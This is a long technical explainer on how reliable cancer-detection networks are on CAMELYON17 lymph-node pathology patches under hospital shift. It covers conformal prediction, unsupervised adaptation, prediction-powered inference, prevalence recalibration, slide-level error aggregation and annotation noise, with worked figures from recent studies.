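A laboratory that reuses a confidence threshold from the training hospitals doesn't know what error rate it will get. Conformal prediction instead uses labelled cases to set the threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. It gives each patch a prediction set, which can be {tumour}, {normal}, both labels or occasionally neither. Coverage is the share of patches whose prediction set contains the true label.

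### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, leaves the detector unchanged and needs n labelled patches that played no part in training. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, set out the procedure in general form. For two classes and a target coverage of 90%, it looks like this:

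1. Give each calibration patch a score for how badly its true label fits the prediction. A simple choice is one minus the probability of the true label, so a tumour patch with a tumour probability of 0.92 scores 0.08.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold q. With 99 calibration patches, it is the 90th lowest score.
3. For a new patch, work out the score each label would have if it were the true one. Every label that scores q or less goes into the set.

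If q is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included in the prediction set. A patch with a tumour probability of 0.92 gets the set {tumour}, and one with 0.60 gets both labels. A very accurate detector might have a q of 0.4. A patch with a tumour probability of 0.55 would then get an empty set, because neither label reaches the new threshold of 0.6.

If a new patch comes from the same source as the 99 calibration patches, its set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 90%, however badly calibrated the detector is. This is because the true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor detector gets a higher q, and its sets contain both labels more often. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 patches, the coverage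 of a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

The ranking argument requires the calibration patches and the new patch to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new hospital breaks this condition. In the earlier example, a stain lowers the predicted tumour probability to 0.10 for every tumour patch and 0.02 for every normal one. With a q of 0.7 from the training hospitals, every patch gets the prediction set {normal}. If half of the patches contain tumour, coverage is 50%.

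Calibrating on labelled patches from the new hospital fixes this. The true labels of its tumour patches score 0.90, so q rises to 0.90. Tumour patches now get both labels and normal patches still get {normal}, so every set contains the true label. But exchangeability can also fail within a hospital. If all the calibration patches come from three slides, they represent only three patients and three rounds of staining, and the guarantee does not extend to patches from another slide.

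### What an average can hide

A detector with 93% coverage on nine tenths of patches and 63% on the other tenth averages 90% coverage (0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 63 = 90), which satisfies the guarantee. The tenth with low coverage could be the patches from one scanner or those with one type of tumour.

Zhou and colleagues measured such a gap on CAMELYON17. They trained a network on hospital 0 and applied it to a mixture of 90% patches from hospital 0 and 10% from hospital 2, the WILDS test hospital. The calibration patches came from the same mixture, so the guarantee applied. To find where the network was least reliable, they took the 50 most similar patches to each patch from a separate labelled set and counted how many the network classified correctly. In the least reliable group, the network classified at most a third of these similar patches correctly, and 17% on average.

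Their own method, audited conformal prediction, splits the labelled sample in two. One part trains an audit model to predict whether the network is right about a patch, and the other part calibrates the sets. In a two-class task, the audit model's output also implies new class probabilities. If the network predicts "normal" and the audit model gives that answer a 20% chance of being right, the tumour probability becomes 0.8. With 1,000 labelled patches, the results were:

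| Method | Coverage, all patches | Average set size, all patches | Coverage, least reliable | Average set size, least reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 90.0% | 1.04 | 22.2% | 1.12 |
| Temperature scaling first | 90.1% | 1.07 | 30.1% | 1.20 |
| Retrained network | 90.2% | 1.20 | 89.3% | 1.35 |
| Audited, average coverage | 90.0% | 1.03 | 87.0% | 1.38 |
| Audited, coverage by group | 90.1% | 1.07 | 86.1% | 1.85 |

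All five methods met the 90% coverage target, but the standard prediction sets left out the true label for nearly four in five of the least reliable patches. Given the coverage of the other groups, these patches can have made up only about 3% of the total, so they barely lowered the average coverage.

The first audited version gave many of the least reliable patches both labels, but its audit model had also learned where to reverse the network's answer. The average set size of 1.38 means that at least 38% of these patches got both labels. For coverage to reach 87%, at least about 79% of the single labels must have been right, whereas the original network was right on about 17% of these patches. The second audited version calibrates separately for patches with low and high audit scores. It mostly gave the least reliable patches both labels, and its guarantee for each group weakens as the audit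 model sorts more patches into the wrong group.

With only 200 labelled patches, the first audited version covered 64% of the least reliable group. A retrained network covered 86% but gave both labels to at least 39% of all patches. Raising the share of hospital 2 to 40%, with 500 labelled patches, increased the standard method's coverage of the least reliable group to 49%, because there were now enough hard patches to affect the threshold.

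The mixture resembles the workload of a laboratory that starts to receive a few slides from elsewhere. A hospital that installs a detector developed elsewhere faces a harder case, because all of its patches come from a hospital the model has not seen.

### Coverage without specificity

Calibration patches from the training hospitals give no guarantee at a new one, but researchers can still measure the coverage there. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, did so with four vision-language models that, like PathGen-CLIP, match patches to written descriptions. They calibrated on the WILDS source hospitals with a target of 95%, then tested on 10,000 patches from hospital 2, half of them tumour. Split conformal prediction gave these results:

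| Model | Accuracy of the top label | Coverage | Average set size | Coverage of the worse class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 62.1% | 94.5% | 1.72 | 90.2% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 42.6% | 89.2% | 1.80 | 81.0% |
| PubMedCLIP | 50.2% | 81.2% | 1.57 | 62.5% |
| MedSigLIP | 40.4% | 95.5% | 1.95 | 91.0% |

MedSigLIP was the only model to reach the target, and it did so by giving nearly every patch both labels. Its top label was right less than half the time. BiomedCLIP came close to the target with 94.5% coverage, but its average set size was 1.72, so at least 72% of patches got both labels. If none of its sets were empty, about 80% of its single labels were right. Conf-OT, a method that adjusts the scores using the calibration and new patches together, reached 100% coverage with all four models by giving every patch both labels.

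Full coverage of this kind is uninformative in a two-class task, because every patch is already known to be either tumour or normal. A program could reach 95% coverage without using the image by giving both labels to 90% of patches and one label at random to the rest. In a task with seven skin diseases, a set of two labels would still narrow the diagnosis.

With two classes, conformal prediction is a form of selective prediction, in which a single label serves as the model's answer and a patch that gets both labels is referred to a pathologist. But the coverage guarantee applies to all patches together, including the referred ones, which always count as correct because their sets contain both labels. If coverage is 90% and half of the patches get both labels, as many as 20% of the single labels can be wrong.

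Akhtar and Tanveer measured how often single labels were correct in a variant of their method that also sets aside patches unlike the reference images. BiomedCLIP gave a single label to 20.9% of patches and was right on 92.0% of those. MedSigLIP gave one to about 0.2% and was right on only 11.5% of those, although its overall coverage was 99.8%. These models had no training on the task beyond the written descriptions, so a stronger detector should produce far fewer double labels. But no conformal method can distinguish tumour from normal tissue if the model's features don't.

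A laboratory can also get a coverage guarantee for tumour patches alone by computing q from labelled tumour patches. For 95% coverage, it needs at least 19 such patches. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes "tumour". If 1% of a hospital's patches contain tumour, the laboratory would have to label about 1,900 randomly chosen patches to find 19.

### What a hospital can do before it has many labels

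A hospital that has just received a detector has few labels of its own or none. It has other options, which differ in what they need and in what they promise:

| Step | Data needed | Guarantee at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate likely shifts | Labelled images from a familiar source | None |
| Adapt on unlabelled slides | Unlabelled patches from the new hospital and access to the network's weights | None |
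| Correct an overall estimate | A small random labelled sample and many unlabelled patches from the new hospital | An unbiased estimate of an average, such as the share of tumour patches |
| Recalibrate prediction sets | A labelled sample exchangeable with future patches | Average coverage, with no limit on set size |

### Simulating shifts before use

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* describes ModelAuditor, a program built on a large language model. The user states what the detector is for and where the hospital will use it. Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 image changes to simulate, such as changes in brightness, hue, blur or compression. The program applies the chosen changes to a sample of familiar images, measures how far performance falls, and suggests random image changes to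 add to the training. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about half a dollar.

For CAMELYON17, the study retrained four networks with the suggested changes. It compared them with networks trained without random changes and with AutoAugment, a fixed recipe developed on everyday photographs. Balanced accuracy at the WILDS test hospital, averaged over three runs, was:

| Network | No random changes | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor's suggestions |
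|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG-19 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Vision transformer | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% |

Most of the benefit came from having random changes at all. The gain over AutoAugment was clear for ResNet-50 and negligible for VGG-19. For the vision transformer it was 2 points, with a standard error of about the same size. The Brier score also improved for every network, falling by 63% for the vision transformer, although higher accuracy alone would lower it.

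The study then gave the retrained vision transformer to a fresh copy of ModelAuditor with no information from the first audit. According to the new audit, the network could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". The network's balanced accuracy was 98.1% on the data the study counted as in-distribution and 88.4% at the test hospital, so its average error rate was about six times as high at the test hospital. The network had improved a great deal, but the audit passed it despite this gap.

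A simulated audit can expose a model's weaknesses, but passing one does not show that the model is ready for use, because the real hospital may differ in ways the simulated changes leave out, such as a different dye or a thicker tissue section. The study acknowledges that simulations can never cover every possible shift and recommends continued monitoring after installation.

### Adapting on unlabelled slides

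The new hospital has plenty of unlabelled patches, which show what its images look like. Many adaptation methods use the network's own predictions on these patches as provisional labels, or pseudo-labels, and continue training on them. This works if most pseudo-labels are right and the errors are scattered. If the new stain causes the network to label many normal patches as tumour, training on those labels makes it more likely to repeat the error.

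Guichemerre, Karimian and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images*, found that adapting a network to a new hospital can leave it giving nearly every patch the same label. They trained a network at centre 0 of CAMELYON17 and adapted it to each of the other centres. At centre 2, five existing adaptation methods produced accuracies between 50.0% and 77.0%. Two of them scored exactly 50.0%, the accuracy of a network that gives every patch in a balanced test set the same label.

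The remedy first finds a class that receives more than its equal share of predictions, which with two classes means more than half. It then selects the most uncertain 5% to 25% of the patches assigned to that class. Training adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for the selected patches, where p is the probability of a patch's current label, and this pushes them away from that label. The penalty for all other patches is −ln p, which pushes them towards their current label. The method repeats the selection at regular intervals as the predictions change. It reached 81.6% at centre 2, and between 74.4% and 93.8% at the other three centres.

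The method does not filter out confident errors. If the network gives a tumour patch a 0.99 probability of being normal, the patch does not count as uncertain, so the method keeps the wrong label and trains on it. Because the penalty −ln p falls as p rises, training also pushes confidence higher, whether the label is right or wrong. After adaptation, high confidence is therefore probably weaker evidence that a patch is classified correctly, and a rejection threshold chosen beforehand no longer applies.

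Adaptation can also make a network worse. In a harder test, Guichemerre and colleagues adapted networks trained on colon tissue. For one type of network, their method raised average accuracy over CAMELYON16 and the five CAMELYON17 centres from 49.3% to 67.1%. But accuracy at centre 1 fell from 58.7% to 41.3%, and detecting that drop would require labels.

The rule for finding an overused class could also cause errors on real slides, where well over 90% of patches are normal. A perfect detector would label nearly all of them "normal", but the method would treat that class as overused and push its most uncertain patches towards "tumour". Guichemerre and colleagues tested adaptation sets with up to 90% normal patches and still got 82.8% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for a balanced set, but they did not test a set with 99% normal patches.

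Labeling even one slide from the new hospital may be a safer choice, since adding one to the training set raised the WILDS baseline's accuracy on that hospital's other slides by about 12 percentage points.

### Correcting an estimate with a small labelled sample

A small labelled sample can also show how far off the detector's overall results are. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, estimating the share of tumour patches at the two held-out hospitals. Their DenseNet-121 classified 96.6% of patches correctly at its training hospitals but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the held-out ones. The true share of tumour patches was 50.0%, but the network's average prediction was 33.9%.

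Prediction-powered inference corrects such an average by measuring the network's error on the labelled patches. With n labelled patches and N unlabelled ones, the estimate is

average of f over the N unlabelled patches + average of (Y − f) over the n labelled patches

where f is the network's prediction and Y is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal. Suppose a pathologist labels 100 random patches and finds tumour in 52, while the network's average prediction for the same 100 is 0.35. The correction is 0.52 − 0.35 = 0.17, and the estimate becomes 0.339 + 0.17 = 0.509. If the labelled and unlabelled patches are random samples from the same population, the estimate is unbiased however poor the network is.

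A poor network can still make the estimate less precise than counting the labelled tumours. Suppose a detector outputs only 0 or 1, misses tumour on 23% of all patches and raises a false alarm on 7%. The difference Y − f then has a variance of 0.30 − 0.16² ≈ 0.27, while the labels alone have a variance of 0.25. With 100 labelled patches and a very large unlabelled set, the standard error is 5.2 points with the detector and 5.0 points with the labels alone.

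Vadlamani and colleagues use two safeguards. First, they train a small correction to the network's predictions on the labelled patches. They divide these patches into groups and check each group with a correction trained on the others, because using the same labels to train and check a correction would bias the estimate. Second, they estimate how much weight to give the original prediction and the correction, and either weight can be zero. They prove that with the best weights and a large enough sample, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone. In small samples the weights are uncertain, so the proof does not rule out a worse estimate.

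With 100 labelled patches from the held-out hospitals, the mean squared error was 72% of the error from the labels alone, about what 139 labels alone would give. A version that adjusts only the weight of the original network had 84% of the labels-only error. With more labels, the new estimates had 53% to 58% of the labels-only error, while the older methods had 76% to 104%. Across this dataset and another from WILDS, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 88% to 99% of trials, depending on the method and the number of labels.

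The guarantee applies only to the average, so even a perfect estimate that half of the patches contain tumour would not identify which ones. A laboratory could also use the formula to estimate the detector's error rate, with Y set to 1 when the detector is wrong about a patch and f set to one minus its confidence. Applied to the patches that pass a rejection threshold, the formula would estimate the error rate among them. Vadlamani and colleagues did not test this use on CAMELYON17. The labelled patches would have to be a random sample of the accepted ones, because if a pathologist labels mainly the doubtful patches, the estimate will miss the confident errors.

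## What patch results show about slides, patients and clinical use

A laboratory considering a cancer detector wants to know how it will perform on whole slides from its own patients. The CAMELYON17-WILDS test score measures only how well the detector classifies small patches, half of them tumour, from ten slides at one hospital. Probabilities that are accurate on those patches can be badly wrong on whole slides, mainly because tumour is much rarer there.

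### Correcting for how rare tumour is

Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on balanced patches and gives one of them a tumour probability of 0.9. The odds of tumour are 9 to 1. The two classes are equally common in the benchmark, so those odds come entirely from the image. In a laboratory where 1% of patches contain tumour, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99, and the two multiply:

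9 × 1/99 = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table:

| Probability on balanced patches | If 5% of patches are tumour | If 1% are tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 91% |

Even for CAMELYON17, it is unclear which column to use, because sources disagree on the share of a slide's patches that contain tumour. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) puts it at about 5%, while the MiniCAMELYON description puts it well under 1%.

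An average also hides large differences between slides. In CAMELYON16, the share of tumour patches on slides with tumour ranged from 0.01% to 70%, with a median of 2%, according to *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images* (Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues, 2017). A patch with a stated probability of 0.9 has a 95% chance of being tumour on the slide with the highest share and less than a 0.1% chance on the slide with the lowest. *PRISM* split the CAMELYON17 patches at random because of similar differences. Keeping each slide in one part would have left some parts with 0.1% tumour and others with 83%.

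Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in tumour share, because it only divides each patch's score difference d, while going from 50% to 1% tumour requires subtracting ln 99 ≈ 4.6 from it. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a constant for each class and fits it together with the temperature. It fits both on labelled images from development, weighting each class by its expected share in use divided by its share in those images. In the 50% to 1% example, a tumour patch gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a normal patch 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The method needs an estimate of the new tumour share but no labelled images from the new site.

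Godau and colleagues tested the weighted correction on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They trained networks on some images from each task, then changed the class mix in the rest until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Ordinary temperature scaling left a calibration error that grew with the imbalance. The weighted correction kept the error close to zero, even when the estimated class shares were slightly off, and lowered the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25% compared with no recalibration. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same datasets, they found only one that mentioned recalibration.

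Those experiments changed only the class mix. The correction assumes that tumour and normal tissue each look the same in both places, but a new stain or scanner changes how they look. The ten-to-one ratio is also far less extreme than the 99 to 1 of a laboratory where 1% of patches are tumour.

The assumption about normal tissue is doubtful for CAMELYON17 even within one hospital. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* (Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues, 2022) makes clear that all 50 outlined slides contain tumour. Every normal patch in CAMELYON17-WILDS therefore comes from a slide with cancer, whereas slides without cancer make up most of a laboratory's work.

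A low corrected probability can still justify a second look. If missing a tumour patch is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every patch with a corrected probability above 0.01 minimises expected harm. When 1% of patches contain tumour, that threshold is equivalent to the benchmark's cut-off of 0.5 before correction. Keeping the benchmark's cut-off in clinical use therefore implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, whether or not anyone made it deliberately.

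### Ten slides and 85,054 patches

Because patches from one slide are so alike, a detector's errors on them tend to occur together. Let ρ be the correlation between being right on one patch and being right on another from the same slide. If each slide supplies m patches, then N patches tell as much about accuracy as

n = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The WILDS test hospital has N = 85,054 patches from ten slides, or about 8,505 per slide. With a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 8,504 × 0.05 ≈ 426, and n is about 200. That correlation is an illustration, not a measurement, so it is worth trying others:

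| Correlation within a slide | Effective number of patches | 95% interval around an accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85,054 | ± 0.3 points |
| 0.01 | About 990 | ± 2.5 points |
| 0.05 | About 200 | ± 5.5 points |
| 0.2 | About 50 | ± 11 points |

Cutting more patches from the same slides hardly raises n, but adding slides would. As m grows, n approaches the number of slides divided by ρ, which is 10/0.05 = 200 in the third row.

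The formula assumes every slide supplies the same number of patches. In WILDS they don't, because slides with large deposits supply most of the tumour patches. If one slide held half of the patches and the other nine shared the rest, a correlation of 0.05 would leave an effective number of about 72.

Two methods tested on the same patches can be compared more precisely than these intervals suggest, because a difficult slide lowers both scores. But the intervals are too narrow for claims about how a detector does at unseen hospitals in general, because the official test set comes from only one. The intervals describe how much accuracy might change with ten other slides from that same hospital.

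### How patch errors add up on a slide

A detector that raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of normal patches would have an excellent result on the benchmark, but it would average five false alarms on a tumour-free slide with 5,000 patches of tissue. If the errors were independent, the chance of no false alarms on that slide would be 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. To keep nine in ten such slides free of false alarms, the detector could make at most one error in about 47,000 normal patches.

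Real slides can be much larger. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the CAMELYON16 slides had a median of 90,000 patches, which would mean 90 false alarms at the same rate. But false alarms cluster, because a detector that mistakes one part of a harmless structure for tumour often mistakes the neighbouring parts too. A pathologist would therefore see fewer suspicious regions than suspicious patches, and more slides would have no false alarms than if patch errors were independent.

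A slide is commonly scored by the highest tumour probability among its patches, so a detector needs to recognise only one patch of a metastasis to find it. A detector that misses 30% of tumour patches will almost certainly find a metastasis that covers 2,000 of them. For a metastasis of three patches, the chance of missing all three is 0.3³ ≈ 3% if the errors are independent, and 30% if the detector always recognises or misses the three together.

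Small deposits also barely affect the patch score, even though they are where pathologists most need help. If 200 of the 40,000 tumour patches in a test set come from micro-metastases and isolated cells, a detector that misses all 200 loses only half a percentage point of sensitivity.

Liu and colleagues scored each slide by its highest-scoring patch and got an AUROC above 0.96 on the CAMELYON16 test slides with every version of their network. One version found 92.4% of individual tumours with an average of eight false alarms per tumour-free slide. It found every macro-metastasis in the validation and test slides, so the tumours it missed were small. A pathologist who searched the same slides for 30 hours found about 73% of the tumours and raised no false alarms. A slide AUROC near 1 is possible even with several false alarms on every tumour-free slide, because it only requires the highest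 score on a tumour slide to exceed the highest score on a tumour-free one.

Errors also accumulate from slides to patients. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean slides and its errors are independent, it flags at least one slide for about 23% of tumour-free patients with five slides each (1 − 0.95⁵). The CAMELYON17 data cannot show how well this estimate holds for real patients, because the organisers assembled each patient from different people's slides. A real patient's slides come from the same body and are processed in the same laboratory run, so their errors would probably be more alike.

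A slide's uncertainty is also different from the uncertainty of its patches. If a detector misses a small metastasis, it labels every patch on the slide normal with high confidence, and averaging those confidences gives a confident wrong answer for the slide. The patch-level calibration error would still be very low, because nearly all of the patches are normal.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the outlines

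When Mehrtens and colleagues reassembled patch predictions into whole slides, the uncertain patches lay along the edges of the hand-drawn outlines throughout the dataset. The tissue is ambiguous there, but the labels there also depend most on how the annotator drew the outline. Liu and colleagues show an example in which the outline around scattered tumour cells also includes fat and normal cells.

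The label-flipping experiments mentioned earlier, on the three hospitals with 3DHistech scans, show what imprecise outlines do to a network. Before flipping any labels, Mehrtens and colleagues put back the thinly covered edge patches that their standard training omits, labelled as tumour. They then flipped a random 25% either of all labels or of the tumour labels along the outline. For the single network, tested each time on the original test patches, the results were:

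| Training labels | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.9% | 0.018 |
| Thinly covered edge patches added | 96.1% | 83.2% | 0.053 |
| Edge patches added, edge labels flipped | 96.8% | 78.8% | 0.047 |
| Edge patches added, any labels flipped | 95.6% | 83.8% | 0.268 |

Calibration error nearly tripled when the researchers put the edge patches back with the labels that the outlines gave them. When they then flipped a quarter of the edge labels, calibration error fell slightly, but balanced accuracy fell by more than four points, presumably because the network learned to call tumour edges normal. A rule about what counts as a tumour patch can therefore change a model's calibration as much as labelling mistakes do. CAMELYON17-WILDS has the most inclusive rule possible, since it labels a patch as tumour if the central square contains even one tumour pixel.

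Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that ensembles resist label noise better than single models. The accuracies they report support this, but the balanced accuracies after edge flips do not. The ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 78.8%, the same as one network, and the dropout ensemble scored 76.6%, against 77.9% for a single dropout model. Test-time augmentation scored highest, with 80.5% for one network and 81.1% for an ensemble.

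Adding the edge patches affects calibration at least as much as moving to a new hospital. It raised the single network's ECE by 0.035, while moving to hospitals with unfamiliar scanners raised it by 0.020 in the same paper. Annotation is therefore too large an influence to ignore. However, the two increases can't be used to divide the uncertainty into an annotation part and a hospital part, because one experiment changed the training labels and the other changed the test slides.

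A difference in the share of edge patches can also look like a hospital effect. Suppose a detector is wrong on 40% of edge patches, where the labels are arbitrary, and on 1% of all others, at every hospital. If 10% of patches are edge patches at the training hospital and 20% at the new one, the error rate rises from 4.9% to 8.8%. The detector's uncertainty rises too, because it is less certain on edge patches. A researcher who saw only the overall figures would conclude that the uncertainty had responded to the new hospital, even though the change in stain and scanner had no effect.

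Two checks would distinguish these explanations. One is to group patches by distance from the nearest outline and compare the hospitals within each group. The other is to have a second pathologist outline the same slides without seeing the first outlines, then measure how often the model is unsure where the two disagree. CAMELYON17's annotations can't be used for the second check because its second observers reviewed existing outlines instead of drawing their own.

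Wrong labels away from the edges, by contrast, make a correct and confident model look overconfident. Liu and colleagues found tumour on two CAMELYON16 training slides labelled normal, which the organisers traced to data-processing errors. They also found incomplete outlines on seven other slides. Jarkman and colleagues' model flagged a micro-metastasis on Swedish slides that was missing from both the reference labels and the hospital's own report, and an antibody stain confirmed it. A pathologist should review a detector's most confident errors before anyone counts them against it.

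### Uncertainty for a whole slide

Mehrtens and colleagues also tested rejection on whole slides, though for a different disease. They predicted microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, from 322 colorectal cancer slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, of which only 59 had it. They held out the 60 slides from two American centres for testing.

In their first attempt, they gave every tumour patch the label of its slide, trained an ensemble of five networks, and averaged the predictions for the most confident 1% of each slide's patches. This gave an average AUROC of 0.62 over five runs. CLAM, an attention-based method that learns how much weight to give each patch, reached 0.72. The patch approach may have done worse because its most confident patches include its most confident errors, and because a slide's label describes many of its patches poorly.

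With CLAM, rejecting the most uncertain slides raised accuracy. An ensemble did better than a single model, while Monte Carlo dropout brought no improvement. Selective prediction can therefore work for slides from unfamiliar centres, but this result comes from only 60 slides. Rejecting a fifth of them removes 12, so a handful of cases can determine how accuracy changes as more slides are rejected.

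The closest test on lymph nodes is a June 2026 study, *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*. It combines five pathology foundation models, each of which turns the patches of a slide into features. For each model, a small attention network takes a weighted average of these features and predicts whether the slide contains metastasis. The five attention networks are trained together, with a loss that penalizes each one for wrong labels and for differing from the predictions of the other four. The slide's uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction.

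The study penalises five models for disagreeing, yet uses their disagreement, measured as mutual information, to estimate uncertainty. It proves that this disagreement can be at most 0.16 times the total penalty, so successful training forces it down. This is a problem if the models also agree where they are wrong. The study acknowledges that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimate. On CAMELYON17, a version with an additional penalty that also aligns the models' internal features had a lower AUROC than the version without it (0.899 against 0.924).

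The CAMELYON17 experiment used Ling and colleagues' slide labels and held out about a fifth of the slides. Mutual learning without the additional penalty had a better AUROC and negative log-likelihood than any single foundation model, but its F1 score was lower than the best single model's (79.3% against 80.6%).

To compare the uncertainty of right and wrong predictions, the study reports Cliff's delta. This is the chance that a random error is more uncertain than a random correct prediction, minus the chance of the reverse. Adding 1 and halving the result turns it into the AUROC for errors, if ties are rare:

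| Training and test slides | Cliff's delta | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON17, held-out patients | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| CAMELYON16, tested on CAMELYON17 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

In both rows, mutual learning separated errors from correct predictions better than Monte Carlo dropout or an ordinary deep ensemble did. The models, test slides and errors all differ between the rows, so the larger value after the change of collection does not mean that uncertainty works better under domain shift. An AUROC of 0.70 is modest. When a misclassified slide is paired at random with a correctly classified one, the misclassified slide gets the lower uncertainty score nearly a third of the time.

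The study also chose an uncertainty threshold on validation slides and applied it unchanged to the test slides. On CAMELYON17, rejection improved every method's F1 score on the validation slides, but only the mutual-learning models kept a gain on the test slides. Both sets came from the same five hospitals, so the other methods' thresholds failed even without a change of hospital. A threshold may therefore also fail at a new laboratory.

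Training on one CAMELYON collection and testing on the other is a limited test of how a model handles new hospitals. The CAMELYON16 slides come from Radboud and Utrecht, which also supplied 400 of the 1,000 slides in CAMELYON17. Another 400 come from the two hospitals whose slides Radboud scanned on its own machine. Only LabPON's 200 slides combine a new hospital with a new scanner. When a model is trained on CAMELYON17 and tested on CAMELYON16, no hospital is new. Some of the difficulty is also unrelated to hospitals, because CAMELYON17 includes slides with only isolated tumour cells and CAMELYON16, according to Litjens and colleagues, does not.

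### A CAMELYON model in Sweden

In a 2022 experiment, Jarkman and colleagues tested a network on slides from Linköping, Sweden. Radboud had trained it on slides from all five Dutch CAMELYON hospitals, with extensive colour augmentation. Some of the Linköping slides were from sentinel nodes, as in the training data, and others were from axillary dissections, in which the surgeon removes lymph nodes from the armpit, often after an earlier operation.

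| Test slides | AUROC for slides | Average share of tumours found |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | 0.969 | 83.8% |
| Linköping, sentinel nodes | 0.929 | 74.4% |
| Linköping, axillary dissections | 0.898 | 50.3% |

The last column averages over six allowances, from one false alarm in four clean slides to eight per slide.

The drop on sentinel nodes was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out lobular carcinoma, which made up about a third of the positive Swedish test slides and an eighth of the positive CAMELYON16 slides. At least part of the apparent hospital effect therefore came from a different mix of cancers. On axillary dissections, the drop in tumours found was statistically significant. The network also produced about 35 false detections per slide on 259 slides without cancer. Many were on scarred fat and reactions to foreign material, which result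 from surgery and are rare in sentinel nodes. This failure could therefore occur with the same stain and scanner if the operation were done for a different reason.

Retraining with local slides and extra examples of the tissue that had caused false alarms cut false detections to 1.3 per slide. The new model missed none of the 24 positive slides in the combined test set. Its AUROC was 0.972 on sentinel nodes and 1 on axillary nodes, but at its working threshold it labelled 18 of 43 negative slides as containing a micro-metastasis. It could also still miss some positive slides in wider use, since a detector that misses 11% of them has about a 6% chance of missing none in a sample of 24.

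### What the five hospitals leave out

CAMELYON17 covers one cancer, one kind of operation and five laboratories in one small country, with slides from procedures between 2006 and 2016. A model that works on slides from all five can handle three scanner types and several staining routines. It may not have been tested on newer scanners, tissue from patients who had chemotherapy before surgery, or the artefacts in a clinical archive whose slides were not selected for research.

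Anyone evaluating a foundation model also has to check whether its pretraining included CAMELYON slides. The mutual-learning study briefly summarises the training data of its five models. According to its summaries, Virchow2 was trained on slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, UNI2-h on slides from Mass General Brigham in Boston, and H-optimus-1 and Hibou-L on proprietary collections. CONCH v1.5 was trained on images with captions, starting from an earlier version of UNI. None of these summaries mentions CAMELYON, but they are too short to rule it out. Only the developers' own list of sources can do that, and outsiders may be unable to check that list when the collection is proprietary.

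*PRISM* limits its conclusions to patches and recommends that hospitals validate models on local data before any clinical use. Godau and colleagues also call validation in the new environment indispensable, even after a correction with strong theoretical backing. This validation has to count slides from different patients, and it needs more of them than a small pilot provides. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of positive slides, a laboratory must test it on 59 positive slides and find no misses. If one slide in five is positive, the laboratory has to collect and read about 300 slides.
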